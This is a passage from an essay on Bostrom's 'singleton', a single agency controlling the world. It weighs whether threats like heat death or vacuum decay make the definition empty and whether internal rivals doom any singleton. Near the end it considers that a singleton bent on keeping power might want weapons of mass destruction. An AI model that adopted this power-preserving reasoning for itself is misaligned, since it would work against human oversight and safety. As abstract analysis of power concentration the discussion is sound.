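Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from physics. An inevitable threat will eliminate an agency whatever it does, though the agency may be able to delay it, and a universal inevitable threat will eliminate every possible agency. The most likely example is the end of the universe, perhaps through heat death, when no energy is left for processing information. Others are running out of an essential resource and vacuum decay, which could send a destructive bubble through space at the speed of light. If even one of these threats is real, no agency can meet Bostrom's requirement that a singleton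 be able to prevent every threat to its existence.

Read literally, the definition then applies to nothing. Counting only threats that somebody could prevent easily fixes this. The change hardly affects the collapse argument, because "for ever" becomes "for as long as physics allows", which might be trillions of years. Under the post's definition, an agency also can't bring about a universal inevitable threat, so the argument gives no reason to think that every singleton must eventually face a rival. Tivy's argument is a more serious challenge, because he expects the rivals to come from inside the singleton.

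If he is right, rival prevention can only postpone the singleton's fall. Self-defence would still be worthwhile, as looking after one's health is for people who know they will die. Threat-blocking would also matter, because an asteroid that the singleton diverted would still have missed the Earth. But a threat-blocker that expected to collapse would have a new reason to limit itself. Bostrom notes that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid developing easy ways to make weapons of mass destruction, because its collapse would leave them to whoever was nearby. A singleton that aimed to stay in power as long as possible might want those weapons. Some coordination would outlast the singleton. The radio stations would keep to their frequencies, since neither gains by switching, but the states it had disarmed would have strong reason to rearm.
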